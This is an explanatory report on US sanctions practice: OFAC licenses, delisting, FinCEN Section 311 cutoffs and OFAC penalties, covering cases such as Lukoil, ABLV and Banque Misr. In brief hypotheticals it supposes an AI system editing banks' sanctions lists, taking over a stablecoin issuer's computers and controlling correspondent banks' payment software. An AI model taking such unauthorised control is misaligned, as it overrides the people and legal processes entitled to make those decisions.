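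OFAC has kept much tighter control over the sale of Lukoil's foreign assets. A third license, number 131, lets buyers negotiate and sign contracts, but *General License No. 131J* (2026) requires each contract to depend on a separate approval from OFAC, so a signed deal can still fail. OFAC issued twelve versions of the license in about eleven months, from the first in November 2025 to version K the following October. Another extension moved the deadline from 21 November to 19 December 2026, according to Kommersant's *Минфин США продлил разрешение на переговоры о продаже зарубежных активов ЛУКОЙЛа* (2026). The short terms let OFAC change its mind every few weeks, but they make it harder for a buyer to plan.

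Three proposed sales have failed:

- **Gunvor:** The Swiss trading group withdrew on 6 November 2025 after the Treasury said it would block the deal, according to S&P Global's *US extends deadline for Russia’s Lukoil to sell international assets* (2025). The Treasury had called Gunvor "the Kremlin's puppet" on social media, which the company denied.
- **Xtellus:** The Treasury also blocked a share swap arranged by this New York investment bank, the trade magazine OE Digital reported.
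- **Carlyle:** The American investment firm reached an agreement in January 2026. It lapsed in late July because OFAC had not approved it, according to Lenta.ru's *Стало известно об истечении срока соглашения о продаже зарубежных активов «Лукойла»* (2026).

On 25 November 2026 a fourth group announced a deal to buy Lukoil's international assets. Its members are the American asset manager Eldridge, the Emirati company Catena, Xtellus, and the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a government lender. Hanley (2026), in *The U.S. Government’s Deal to Buy Lukoil’s Assets, Explained*, values the assets at $20 billion and calls the agreement exclusive, but Lukoil says it is still negotiating with other buyers, according to Inquisitr's *Boehly-led Eldridge group agrees to buy Lukoil's international assets* (2026). To avoid sending cash to Russia, the group would buy shares in Lukoil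 and other Russian companies from Western investors and pay with those shares.

The Treasury still has to approve the sale. The plan resembles the share swap the Treasury rejected a year earlier, except that the US government would now own part of the business. This creates a conflict of interest, because one arm of the government would be judging another's purchase. A DFC official defended the lender's role as protecting American interests and keeping rivals out, according to Associated Press' *US-led consortium agrees to acquire assets from Russian oil company Lukoil* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the administration of getting around a congressional ban on DFC investment in Russia. The assets are outside Russia, so it isn't obvious that the ban applies, but Lukoil would still receive something valuable for them.

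### Venezuela

American forces captured Venezuela's ruler, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. OFAC then opened much of the country's oil trade without first ending the sanctions. Holland & Knight reports that OFAC had issued more than a dozen general licenses by August. These let established American companies buy and refine Venezuelan oil, deal with the state oil company PdVSA, and supply diluents, the light liquids that make heavy crude easier to pump. Most exclude deals involving Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, and some also exclude companies controlled from China. Many require detailed reports.

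Some licenses also specify where the money goes. Suppose a Texas refiner buys $50 million of crude from PdVSA. Under Executive Order 14373, it pays into an account controlled by the US government rather than paying PdVSA. The oil can leave Venezuela immediately, but Venezuela can't use the proceeds until the US government releases them.

Unlike an ordinary freeze, which keeps money out of use, this arrangement lets trade continue and lets American officials influence how another government uses its main source of income. Supporters can argue that it protects the money from corrupt officials and, because the order shields it from court claims, from Venezuela's many creditors. But it also gives Washington an incentive to keep the sanctions in place, because they make oil buyers accept the condition.

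### Iran

The United States used a license as an early concession in its June 2026 agreement with Iran. General License X, which OFAC published on 22 June, allowed the production, sale and delivery of Iranian oil and petrochemicals for 60 days. It also covered insurance, fuel for ships, salvage and other services the trade needs. Some of the oil could come from sanctioned producers.

The license was due to expire on 21 August. The law firm Steptoe describes it as revoked, but doesn't give a date. On 24 August, as part of Operation Economic Outcast, OFAC indefinitely suspended five other general licenses, which had covered family remittances, conferences, sport, academic exchanges and some courses taught outside Iran. The remittance license had been available for almost 14 years. OFAC gave people until 8 September to wind down, on condition that any payment to a blocked person went into a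 blocked account in the United States.

An Iranian American in Los Angeles might send her mother in Shiraz $500 a month. Until August, her bank could process the payment under the general license. From 8 September, she needed a specific license. Two days later, OFAC's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) announced a "presumption of denial" for such applications, with exceptions where the law requires a license and in certain circumstances, such as a risk to life or environmental safety. The daughter might get a license if her mother needed urgent surgery, but probably not if the money was for rent.

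Debevoise argues that none of the suspended licenses gave the regime meaningful support, and that the campaign now also targets academics, athletes and ordinary families. Stopping small family payments seems hard to justify, even if the Treasury could reply that any dollars entering Iran help its economy, because the government could have capped the payments instead.

### Licenses in bargaining

A license is convenient to offer in negotiations because the President can grant it without a vote in Congress and withdraw it quickly if the other side breaks its promises. The Lukoil licenses seem to have worked this way too. OFAC said it had allowed sale talks in order to help Lukoil give up its foreign assets and to cut off more funding to Russia.

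The same flexibility makes a license less valuable to the country receiving it. Iran could sell oil for 60 days, but few companies would build a refinery on a 60-day permission. Iran also had reason to discount further American promises after the license ended. A longer license would attract more business, but the United States would lose some leverage.

Domestic politics also affects these decisions. On 9 October 2026, OFAC licensed imports of Russian diesel until soon after the November elections. In *October 9, 2026*, Mr. Sanctions (2026) suggested that the administration cared more about high diesel prices than about denying Russia dollars. The timing supports this suspicion but doesn't prove it, since the war with Iran had also made fuel expensive.

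### Why banks stay away

The diesel license also shows why OFAC's permission may not be enough. Members of both parties in Congress argued that the shipments would violate a 2022 ban on Russian energy imports. The Associated Press reports that state and federal officials warned ports, fuel distributors and banks that they could face legal consequences if they helped. Two tankers heading for the United States changed course.

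Banks faced a similar problem under General License X from terrorism laws and victims' lawsuits, because the Revolutionary Guards, a designated terrorist organization, were heavily involved in the oil trade.

Even without such risks, the business may not be worth the trouble. If a bank earns $40 on a payment and its lawyers need an hour to check that the payment fits the license, the bank loses money. It may also have to stop again when the license expires, perhaps while a cargo is still at sea. Carlyle's plan to buy Lukoil's assets reportedly delayed payment and transfer for three years. Sanctions lawyer Jeremy Paner called that "an eternity" in terms of OFAC permissions, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Jeremy Paner Analyzes Compliance Factors in Carlyle’s Lukoil Deal*.

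OFAC tries to reassure banks by publishing guidance and sometimes writing to them directly. But a letter from the Treasury can't bind a future administration or stop a private lawsuit. In 2007 the US government wanted to return money to North Korea but struggled to find a bank willing to handle it.

### Slow and secret decisions

Lawyers, exporters and aid groups have long complained that licensing is slow and that OFAC doesn't explain itself well. Carlyle waited about six months for approval to buy Lukoil's foreign assets and didn't get it. Lenta.ru's *Американский фонд подтвердил прекращение попыток купить зарубежные активы «Лукойла»* (2026) cites media reports that the deal had stalled in the White House. A better application to OFAC might therefore not have helped. Applicants usually cannot see how OFAC treated their competitors, because it doesn't routinely publish specific licenses.

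The Treasury usually says that each license application raises its own foreign policy questions, and that the time needed depends on the complexity of the case, consultation with other agencies and the number of applications waiting. Many people don't need to apply because a general license covers them. An applicant who is refused has no formal appeal within OFAC, but can ask it to reconsider if there is new information, or can sue.

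This is a reasonable defense of discretion, but it doesn't justify so much secrecy. OFAC could publish typical waiting times and refusal rates for every program without revealing anything about a particular deal. Giving reasons would be harder in a case like Lukoil's, where the administration may be using the decision to bargain with Moscow.

### Getting off the list

A license does not remove the target from the SDN List. To get off the list, the target can petition OFAC, arguing that the listing was wrong or that circumstances have changed. The Turkish importer might show that the Iranian businessman has sold his interest, that his brother no longer controls the account and that independent directors now run the company. OFAC usually sends questions, checks the answers and consults other agencies. It has no fixed deadline, and the target can apply again if OFAC refuses.

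Large companies sometimes negotiate their way off the list. OFAC listed the Russian aluminum producer Rusal and its parent, En+, in April 2018 because of their links to the oligarch Oleg Deripaska. Aluminum prices jumped, and OFAC repeatedly extended the wind-down licenses while it negotiated with the companies. Deripaska cut his stake in En+ from about 70 percent to just under 45 percent, and the companies agreed to more independent directors and continuing disclosure to the Treasury. OFAC removed them in January 2019 but kept Deripaska himself on the list. The House voted overwhelmingly against the deal, and opponents in the Senate fell three votes short of the 60 they needed. Critics thought Deripaska's allies still held too much of En+. Supporters could point out that he had given up majority ownership, which was much of what the sanctions were meant to achieve.

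OFAC says it removes hundreds of people and companies a year, compared with more than 2,300 additions in 2023. The number of removals is a poor guide to a petitioner's chances because many removals follow policy changes. When Trump ended the Syria sanctions program in June 2025, OFAC removed 518 names in one day. Other removals correct old or mistaken entries, such as the 84 OFAC deleted in 2026.

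Removal from the list unfreezes the target's property and lets Americans deal with the target again, unless another sanction still applies. A bank doesn't have to reopen the target's account and may keep the name on its internal list. Other governments may also keep their own sanctions. An AI system that could edit the lists at many banks might restore a company's payments faster than removal by OFAC would. But those payments would still be illegal while the company remained on OFAC's list, and the next update of OFAC's data could put the name back on the banks' lists.

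## Cutting off a foreign bank under Section 311

A foreign bank can lose its dollar accounts without appearing on the SDN List. Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the September 11 attacks, lets the Treasury find that a foreign bank is of "primary money laundering concern" and restrict the accounts that American banks keep for it. FinCEN exercises this power and can also apply it to a whole country. The earliest targets in FinCEN's *Special Measures for Jurisdictions, Financial Institutions, or International Transactions* are Ukraine and Nauru, in December 2002, and later ones include Iran and North Korea.

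### The finding and the five measures

FinCEN has to decide that "reasonable grounds exist for concluding" that a bank is of primary money laundering concern. It doesn't have to show that the bank broke American law or knew what its customers were doing. It must consult the Secretary of State and the Attorney General and consider how far the bank serves money launderers, how much legitimate business it does, and whether the proposed action would be enough to protect against financial crime.

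FinCEN then chooses among five *special measures*:

1. American banks must keep records or file reports on transactions that involve the target, including who sent the money.
2. They must find out who really owns certain accounts that foreigners hold in the United States.
3. They must identify the people who use the target's *payable-through accounts*, which let a foreign bank's customers make payments directly from its American account.
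4. They must identify the customers who use its ordinary correspondent accounts.
5. They may not keep correspondent or payable-through accounts for the target, or may do so only on conditions that FinCEN sets.

FinCEN can impose the first four special measures by order, but the order expires after 120 days unless a regulation replaces it. The fifth always needs a regulation. FinCEN must publish a proposal with its reasons, invite written comments, respond to the important ones and publish a final rule. It must also consult the Federal Reserve and other regulators. It must consider the cost to American banks, the effect on legitimate business and the payment system, what other countries are doing, and US foreign policy.

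FinCEN usually proposes a complete ban. It explains why in *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Banque Misr UAE as a Financial Institution* (2026), which concerns an Egyptian state bank's five branches in the United Arab Emirates. FinCEN argues that recording the name of whoever sent a payment would achieve little, because the sender would be a front company set up to hide the real owner. This argument is convincing against the first measure but less convincing against every possible condition on an account. FinCEN could, for example, allow only the payments of customers whose ownership an outside auditor had checked.

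### Why not just designate the bank?

| | Designation | Special measure five |
|---|---|---|
| National emergency | Most programs need one | Not needed |
| Who must comply | All US persons | US banks, securities and futures brokers, and mutual funds |
| The target's property | US persons freeze it | The target keeps it |
| When it takes effect | On publication | After a proposal, comments and a final rule |
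| Dealings outside finance | Generally illegal | Still legal |

Section 311 does not freeze ordinary customers' money, and it lets FinCEN choose which parts of a bank to target. FinCEN's proposal covers only Banque Misr's branches in the Emirates, not its headquarters in Egypt or its operations elsewhere. Designating only the Emirati branches for sanctions would be harder, because a branch is legally part of its parent bank.

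The Treasury used both tools on 28 August 2026. FinCEN proposed its rule against Banque Misr UAE, and OFAC designated the manager of Bank Melli's Dubai branch and a Hong Kong front company, Kameng Trading, according to U.S. Treasury's *Iran’s Access to UAE Banks Targeted Under Operation Economic Outcast*. Americans had to freeze Kameng's property at once, but they could still legally keep accounts for Banque Misr UAE because FinCEN's rule was only a proposal.

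A final rule would also cover indirect payments. Suppose the rule takes effect and a Dubai trader who banks with Banque Misr UAE wants to buy palm oil from the producer in Jakarta. Banque Misr UAE no longer has an account in New York, so it tries to send the dollars through its account at the Istanbul bank, which uses Bank A.

1. Bank A has reason to believe that the Istanbul bank serves Banque Misr UAE. It must warn the Istanbul bank not to give the branches access to its account. An email is enough.
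2. The Istanbul bank sends the payment anyway. Bank A's software finds Banque Misr UAE's name in the message, and the bank refuses the payment. Bank A doesn't freeze the money, because no one on the SDN List has an interest in it.
3. If the Istanbul bank keeps sending such payments, Bank A may have to close its account.

FinCEN expects banks to catch names that appear in the message or that their normal screening would detect. If the Istanbul bank removed the name, Bank A would probably miss it. But the Istanbul bank would then risk its own dollar business for one customer, and few banks would consider that worthwhile.

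### Banco Delta Asia

A proposed rule can do serious damage before it is final, as it did to Banco Delta Asia, a small, family-owned bank in Macau. On 15 September 2005, FinCEN found the bank to be of primary money laundering concern and proposed to ban it from correspondent accounts. FinCEN alleged that the bank had served North Korean agencies and front companies for more than 20 years and had accepted large cash deposits that included counterfeit dollars. The bank denied wrongdoing. Auditors working for the Macau authorities reportedly found weak controls, but no sign that the bank had knowingly passed large amounts of counterfeit money.

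Customers withdrew about a third of the bank's deposits within days. Macau's government took over the bank's management before the end of the month and froze about $25 million in some 50 accounts linked to North Korea. The United States had not frozen anything and had no power to do so under Section 311. Banks elsewhere began closing their North Korean accounts because they feared being targeted next.

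North Korea made the return of its money a condition for progress in talks on its nuclear program. In February 2007 the United States agreed to resolve the dispute. FinCEN issued its final rule on 14 March, and a few days later American officials said North Korea would get all $25 million back.

The money was supposed to go to a North Korean account at the Bank of China in Beijing, but the Bank of China refused to take it. Other commercial banks were just as reluctant. The Treasury had spent 18 months warning them about this money, and an official's assurance that one transfer was safe couldn't remove the risk to their reputation, or guarantee that a later administration would agree. Officials eventually arranged a route through public institutions:

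- Macau's monetary authority sent the funds to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.
- The New York Fed sent them to Russia's central bank.
- Russia's central bank passed them to a commercial bank in Khabarovsk, in Russia's Far East, where North Korea had an account.

The money arrived in June 2007, and North Korea shut down its Yongbyon reactor the following month.

Supporters of Section 311 consider the case a success because one notice about a small bank damaged North Korea's access to banks around the world. But the pressure was much harder to remove than to apply, because foreign banks could refuse North Korea's business even if the United States withdrew its objection to the transfer.

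### FBME goes to court

Courts review Section 311 rules much as they review designations, and the government can again show classified evidence to the judge alone. The system's most thorough test involved FBME, a Tanzanian bank that did most of its business through its Cyprus branch. In July 2014, FinCEN accused the bank of serving criminals, a Hezbollah financier, and a front company for Syria's weapons program. Cyprus's central bank took over the branch within days.

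FinCEN issued a final rule a year later, and FBME sued in Washington:

- **August 2015:** Judge Christopher Cooper suspended the rule the day before it was due to take effect. He thought FinCEN had probably broken the law by withholding unclassified evidence from FBME and by not properly considering milder measures.
- **March 2016:** FinCEN issued a second rule after disclosing more evidence and taking new comments.
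- **September 2016:** Cooper sent the second rule back. FinCEN had relied partly on suspicious activity reports about FBME, and the bank had objected that the figures meant little without a comparison to other banks. FinCEN had not answered this objection adequately.
- **December 2016:** FinCEN published a supplement that responded to it.
- **April 2017:** Cooper upheld the rule.

As in a challenge to a designation, the judge never decided for himself whether FBME was a money launderer, so FinCEN could correct its mistakes and try again. FBME won twice in court before losing the case. By the time of the final ruling, it had been without its Cyprus license for more than a year.

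The FBME litigation forced FinCEN to disclose more evidence and give better reasons. It is probably partly why FinCEN discussed milder measures at length in the Banque Misr proposal.

### What a proposal can do by itself

ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks, collapsed before FinCEN had finished collecting comments on its proposal to cut the bank off. The proposal, announced on 13 February 2018, would have banned ABLV from US correspondent accounts. FinCEN alleged that ABLV had made money laundering a central part of its business and had bribed Latvian officials, which the bank denied. Customers withdrew hundreds of millions of euros, and ABLV could no longer make dollar payments. Within a week, the European Central Bank (ECB) asked Latvia's regulator to stop the bank's payments. Soon afterwards the ECB declared that ABLV was failing or likely to fail, and on 26 February ABLV's shareholders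 voted to close the bank.

No American bank was legally required to drop ABLV during those 13 days. But a correspondent bank that had read FinCEN's allegations had little reason to keep such a risky customer, especially when it might have to close the account anyway. Depositors could predict this, so even those who doubted the allegations had reason to withdraw their money. FinCEN recorded a further action on ABLV on 26 September 2024. This was probably a withdrawal of the proposal rather than a final rule, since the bank had been in liquidation for six years.

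Banca Privada d'Andorra had a similar experience in March 2015. Andorra's authorities took over the bank after FinCEN's proposal, and its Spanish subsidiary filed for insolvency within a week. FinCEN withdrew the finding and the proposal in February 2016. The bank's former majority owners sued, but a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2017, partly because FinCEN had already withdrawn the notices they were challenging and a ruling was unlikely to restore the bank.

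A bank that FinCEN proposes to cut off may close mainly for other reasons. Switzerland's financial regulator revoked MBaer Merchant Bank's license and ordered its liquidation on 6 February 2026, almost three weeks before FinCEN's proposal, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). ABLV was unusually easy to destroy because it relied on foreign depositors. A bank backed by a rich government could probably survive much longer.

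### Orders without a proposal

Congress has created two faster powers. A January 2021 law covers banks and other financial firms involved in Russian illicit finance, and an April 2024 law covers those involved in trafficking fentanyl and other illegal opioids. Both let the Treasury impose any of the five special measures by order, without a proposal or a comment period. Both also let it ban transfers to or from the target, even if they don't go through the target's correspondent accounts.

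FinCEN first used the Russia power in January 2023, against the crypto exchange Bitzlato. It issued its first fentanyl orders on 25 June 2025, against the Mexican banks CIBanco and Intercam and the Mexican brokerage Vector. It accused them of laundering money for cartels and of processing payments to Chinese suppliers of the chemicals used to make fentanyl. All three denied the accusations.

The payments for chemicals that FinCEN described were small, at about $2.1 million for CIBanco, $1.5 million for Intercam and $1 million for Vector. CIBanco and Intercam together had more than $11 billion in assets. Critics could reasonably ask why such small sums justified a complete cutoff. FinCEN also alleged direct contact with cartel members, which would be serious whatever the sums, but it didn't publish enough evidence for outsiders to check the allegation. Mexico's finance ministry said it had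 not received proof of wrongdoing.

Mexican regulators still took over the management of all three firms within days. The ban was due to start on 21 July, but FinCEN postponed it twice, finally to 20 October, to give Mexico time to move customers and trusts elsewhere. By then CIBanco had given up its license, Intercam had sold most of its business to another Mexican bank, and Vector had transferred its clients to another brokerage.

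The delays suggest that the comment period matters less than it seems. A firm that depends on dollars may start to collapse as soon as FinCEN names it, even if the ban is not yet in force. But the order did remove the firms' chance to respond before FinCEN decided.

### Huione

Section 311 was slower, and perhaps less effective, against Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate that dealt heavily in cryptocurrency. FinCEN (2025) accuses it of laundering the profits of online investment scams, as well as money stolen by the Lazarus Group, which hacks for North Korea. Huione's marketplace, Haowang Guarantee, had processed at least $49 billion in crypto since 2021, according to the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. Its merchants sold money laundering services, technology for scams and equipment for detaining people.

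FinCEN announced its finding and proposal on 1 May 2025. It issued the final rule in October, and the rule took effect on 17 November, more than six months after the proposal. FinCEN reports that during that time Huione Pay disappeared from Cambodia's list of licensed payment firms and its website went offline. FinCEN still thought the group had no meaningful program to prevent money laundering.

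Special measure five closes bank accounts, so it can't directly stop two people from exchanging crypto. Huione had created a dollar stablecoin that it advertised as impossible to freeze. If the token had no built-in blacklist, even an AI system that took over the issuer's computers might not be able to freeze it. The rule could still make it harder for Huione's customers to turn crypto into dollars in a bank account, which would hinder anyone trying to buy a house with the profits of a scam.

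### Banque Misr UAE

Four days after launching Operation Economic Outcast, the Treasury used Section 311 against Banque Misr, a much more ordinary bank that has operated in the Emirates for more than 50 years. Its five branches there have about $6 billion in assets and three correspondent accounts at American institutions. Bessent had promised to announce a sanctioned financial institution that week, but Debevoise noted that the government didn't sanction any institution with immediate effect.

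FinCEN estimates that the branches processed about $1.8 billion between January 2024 and June 2026 for 103 companies that were potentially fronts for Iranian shadow banking. It describes three of them:

| Customer | Amount processed | Alleged connection |
|---|---|---|
| Alpa Trading | Over $32 million, 2024 to 2025 | Bought goods for Iran's defense ministry and Revolutionary Guards |
| Naba Alzaki Raw Materials Trading | Over $29 million, March to July 2025 | Front company for an Iranian exchange house |
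| Midas Oil Trading | Over $1 million, January 2025 | Laundered money for Iran's Supreme Leader, according to press reports |

These three customers account for only about 3 percent of the $1.8 billion. The public can't check the rest, because FinCEN doesn't name the other 100 companies. Screening against the SDN List would not have caught Naba Alzaki, since OFAC designated it a year after the payments. Better checks on the company's ownership might have, and FinCEN considers the bank's controls inadequate.

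FinCEN's totals also suggest the problem was shrinking, though it was still large. About $520 million of the payments came in the latest 12 months, or $43 million a month, compared with roughly $71 million a month before that. FinCEN admits that it doesn't know the full extent of the branches' legitimate business, so it can't say what share of their payments was suspicious. It assumes that some of the business is legitimate and concludes that the risk outweighs it.

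The Emirates' central bank ordered an urgent review of Banque Misr's branches there, as Ata reported in *Banque Misr under urgent UAE review following US money-laundering concern*. On 30 August the Emirati and Egyptian central banks issued a joint statement to reassure customers, according to *Banque Misr branches in Emirates 'conducting business as usual'* (The National, 2026). In mid-September, *Banque Misr races to avert US blacklisting over Iran-linked transactions* (Africa Intelligence, 2026) reported that the bank was privately enlisting financiers, diplomats and Gulf allies to avert the cutoff.

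On 22 September, Banque Misr announced a preliminary agreement to transfer its UAE branches to the National Bank of Egypt (Ata, *Banque Misr’s UAE branches are set to move*). The Emirates' central bank gave its preliminary approval (CairoScene, *National Bank of Egypt to Acquire Banque Misr's UAE Branches*, 2026). Banque Misr's statement attributed the plan to changes in international banking. An analyst quoted in *Egypt-UAE Banking Ties Tested by US Sanctions Threat* (Njiraini, 2026) also thought it might be a commercial decision to consolidate the two banks' operations. The timing makes American pressure a more likely explanation.

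The transfer to the National Bank of Egypt could create a legal problem for FinCEN, which defined its target as Banque Misr's branches, offices and subsidiaries in the Emirates. The proposed rule would probably not cover them once they belonged to another bank, even though the Egyptian government owns both banks and many of the same customers and employees could remain. FinCEN could propose a new rule against the National Bank of Egypt, or accept the transfer if the new owner closed suspicious accounts and improved its checks.

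Comments on the proposal closed on 1 October. FinCEN seems not to have issued a final rule by mid-November, when Njiraini still described the American action as a threat. It isn't publicly clear whether the three American correspondents have closed the branches' accounts. Pape (2026) points out in *U.S. banks may need to blacklist UAE branches of Banque Misr* that a final rule would involve every American correspondent bank, not just those three, since each would have to guard against indirect payments.

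An AI system that controlled the three correspondents' payment software could stop the branches' direct dollar payments within minutes, without any finding or comment period. The branches could then ask another foreign bank with a New York account to send their payments. To block those payments too, the AI would need access to many more American banks, or some way to persuade foreign banks that they would lose their own accounts if they helped Banque Misr. A long enough interruption might also start a run on deposits, as happened at ABLV. But the two central banks could truthfully tell customers that no government had acted against the branches, and could lend the branches dollars until the accounts worked again.

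So far, Banque Misr UAE has not failed as ABLV did. It had a government owner, and within days of the proposal two central banks publicly promised that the branches would operate normally, even though one of them had just ordered a review. The Washington Institute, a think tank focused on the Middle East, suggested that the proposal could warn other banks.

If so, the Treasury soon issued a second warning. On 2 December 2026, it proposed the same ban for the Emirati branches of Pakistan's United Bank Limited (UBL) (Lawder, Shahid and Maccioni, *US Treasury moves to block UAE branches of Pakistan's United Bank Limited*, 2026). FinCEN had identified 18 potential front companies that moved over $775 million through the branches from January 2024, according to IANS's *US Treasury proposes cutting UAE branches of Pakistani bank off from dollar* (2026). About $495 million of this moved between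 August 2025 and August 2026, so suspicious activity was growing at UBL while it declined at Banque Misr.

OFAC also designated Omer Farooq Butt, a UBL manager in Dubai whom it accused of teaching customers to falsify their business activities and get past the bank's checks. If this is true, the payments weren't all honest mistakes. The Emirates' central bank took a harder line this time. Varghese reports in *UAE Central Bank finds anti-money laundering violations at United Bank, weighs action* that it found violations of money laundering rules at UBL and was considering action.

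### Punished before being heard?

Critics of Section 311 argue that a target can lose its business before it has any real chance to defend itself. ABLV had the right to comment on FinCEN's proposal, but its shareholders voted to close the bank less than two weeks later. A target can't easily challenge a proposal in court either, because judges normally review only an agency's final decisions. If FinCEN later withdraws the proposal, there may be no case left to hear, as happened when the owners of Banca Privada d'Andorra sued.

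The government argues that Section 311 protects the American financial system and does not punish foreign banks, which have no right to an account in New York. A target can submit evidence before the rule becomes final, and the FBME case showed that a court will reject a rule if FinCEN ignores that evidence. The government also argues that disclosing more evidence could reveal informants or confidential bank reports. And illicit payments can continue while FinCEN reads comments. FinCEN gave this reason for allowing only 30 days to comment on Banque Misr UAE, and said the period balanced a fair hearing against the risk to national security.

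Urgency doesn't fully explain FinCEN's approach, because it shortened the comment period but apparently still had no final rule six weeks after the period ended. The delay makes more sense if the Treasury wanted to keep the threat in place while Egypt and the Emirates negotiated. This can be a good outcome for everyone if the branches get better management and keep their dollar accounts, but it also lets the government get much of what it wants from an accusation it may never have to defend in court.

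FinCEN could reduce the unfairness without giving up the power. Before announcing a proposal, it could privately show its unclassified evidence to the bank's home regulator and give the regulator a few weeks to act. This would be unwise if the regulator were corrupt or likely to warn the bank's customers, but FinCEN already judges whether it can trust foreign authorities when it shares intelligence with them. FinCEN could also promise a decision within a fixed time after comments close, so that an innocent bank wouldn't operate for years under an unproven accusation.

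## Civil penalties and criminal prosecutions

Banks obey OFAC largely because violations can be expensive. OFAC can impose civil penalties, which are fines that don't require a criminal trial. The Justice Department can also prosecute deliberate violations.

### How OFAC calculates a penalty

Because liability is strict, a bank can owe a penalty even for a payment it sent by mistake. Under IEEPA, the maximum penalty for each violation is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If Bank A's software missed the listed Turkish importer's name and the bank forwarded the importer's $5 million payment, Bank A could in theory owe $10 million.

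OFAC usually starts much lower. The starting figure, called the base penalty, depends on whether the violator reported the violation voluntarily and whether the case was "egregious". Answering a subpoena doesn't count as reporting voluntarily. OFAC's enforcement guidelines, as published by eCFR, use "egregious" for particularly serious violations, judged mainly by whether the violator acted willfully or recklessly and whether its managers knew.

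The grid in OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) would give these base penalties for the $5 million payment:

| | Bank A reports it voluntarily | OFAC finds out another way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | $188,850 (half the payment, up to a cap) | $377,700 (an amount from a schedule, up to a cap) |
| Egregious | $5 million (half the maximum) | $10 million (the maximum) |

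If Bank A discovers the mistake and reports it, the penalty would probably be at most $188,850. If the bank instead hid the mistake, and the cover-up led OFAC to treat the case as egregious, its expected penalty would be higher than that once the chance of discovery passed about 2 percent.

Penalties depend heavily on whether a company reported its violations and whether OFAC considered them egregious. Interactive Brokers, an American brokerage, reported its violations and paid about $11.8 million in 2025, against a possible maximum of more than $5 billion, according to JD Supra's *OFAC Enforcement Spotlight*. The private equity firm IPI Partners did not report its violations, but OFAC considered them non-egregious. Its base penalty was $14,356,690 and it paid $11,485,352, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap*. Extreme Networks, an American equipment maker, reported nine orders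 from a Russian manufacturer of air defense missiles. OFAC considered the case egregious, so the base penalty was nine times $188,850, or $1,699,650. OFAC then reduced it by 10 percent to $1,529,685, according to Mr. Sanctions' *OFAC Penalizes Extreme Networks $1,529,685* (2026).

A settlement from February 2026 fell into the most expensive category. An American living abroad had helped to run four Syrian real estate companies, and OFAC (2026) counted 20 egregious violations that the person had not reported. The calculation was short:

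- **Base penalty:** 20 × $377,700 = $7,554,000
- **Settlement:** $7,554,000 ÷ 2 = $3,777,000

The guidelines explain only part of that discount. They generally allow up to 25 percent off for a first violation, which would have left about $5.7 million. They also allow credit for cooperation, but OFAC said this person cooperated so late that the credit was "highly limited". OFAC did not say how much each factor reduced the penalty. The United States had lifted most of its Syria sanctions by then. OFAC insists that this is no defense, but it may have made officials more willing to compromise.

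Before imposing a penalty, OFAC sends a notice of the proposed amount and allows 30 days for a reply. Many cases end in a settlement, in which OFAC makes no final finding that anyone broke the law. Otherwise it can issue a penalty notice, which creates a debt to the government. The target can then sue in federal court, but IEEPA cases have no earlier hearing before an administrative judge, as Mr. Sanctions' *Did OFAC Just Change How Sanctions Penalties Work* (2026) explains. ExxonMobil won such a lawsuit in 2019. A judge in Texas threw out a $2 million penalty because OFAC had not given the company fair notice that its contracts with a Russian oil company were illegal. (A listed executive had signed them, but the company itself was not blocked.)

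### How much OFAC collects

Yearly totals vary widely because one or two cases can account for most of a year's total. The table draws on OFAC's *2021 Enforcement Information*, Morrison Foerster's *OFAC Year in Review 2023* and Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement*. For 2026, it adds four later announcements to Holland & Knight's count of five actions by August.

| Year | Public actions | Total |
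|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 20 | $20.9 million |
| 2022 | 16 | $42.7 million |
| 2023 | 17 | Over $1.5 billion |
| 2024 | 12 | About $49 million |
| 2025 | 14 | Over $265 million |
| 2026, to the end of October | At least 9 | At least $20.3 million |

Most of the 2025 total came from a penalty against GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm. GVA had managed an investment for Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian billionaire, while knowing that OFAC had listed him. It also failed to comply properly with a subpoena. OFAC imposed the maximum penalty, about $216 million. Without that case, the year's total would have been roughly the same as in 2024. If a firm can't or won't pay a penalty, the Treasury has to collect the debt or ask the Justice Department to recover it.

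The 2026 cases include some very small violators. Pegasus Worldwide Logistics, a California freight company with about a dozen employees, agreed to pay $175,015 after it shipped a machine from a sanctioned Chinese supplier without recognizing the supplier's name, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Pegasus Worldwide Logistics Settles with OFAC for $175,015* (2026).

Four days later, Bank of America settled 475 apparent violations for $11.7 million. One cause was software that chose the intermediary banks for cross-border payments. Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026) reports that the software relied on a vendor's directory, which included banks that OFAC had blocked. Bank of America was responsible for the payments even though software had chosen the route and another company had supplied the data. The bank would still be liable if an AI system chose the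 route.

The OFAC settlement was the smaller part of the bank's trouble. The Treasury announced what it called record enforcement actions against Bank of America the same day, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Sanctions-Adjacent?* (2026).

### What prosecutors add

Prosecutors have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a violation was willful, which generally means the defendant knew the conduct was illegal. Each violation carries a maximum fine of $1 million and, for a person, up to 20 years in prison. In 2024, Congress doubled the time limit for bringing both civil and criminal cases from five years to ten, as OFAC's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025) records.

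Courts can also order *forfeiture*, which takes money connected with the crime. In a large bank case, the forfeited amount can be far larger than the fine, because the bank may have moved billions of dollars illegally.

A bank can't go to prison, so prosecutors usually negotiate. Some banks plead guilty, while others sign a *deferred prosecution agreement*, under which prosecutors file charges, put them on hold, and drop them if the bank meets certain conditions. Loyal Bank, an offshore bank in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, signed one in a case that did not involve sanctions. It paid $2 million and had to cooperate for a year, and a judge dismissed the charges in June 2026, according to Willkie's *Federal prosecutors dismiss criminal indictments against Loyal Bank* (2026).

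An agreement may also require the company to pay for a *monitor*, an outside expert who checks its compliance and reports to the government. Through a monitor, officials can get information from inside a foreign company that they could not easily get with subpoenas.

### Causing someone else's violation

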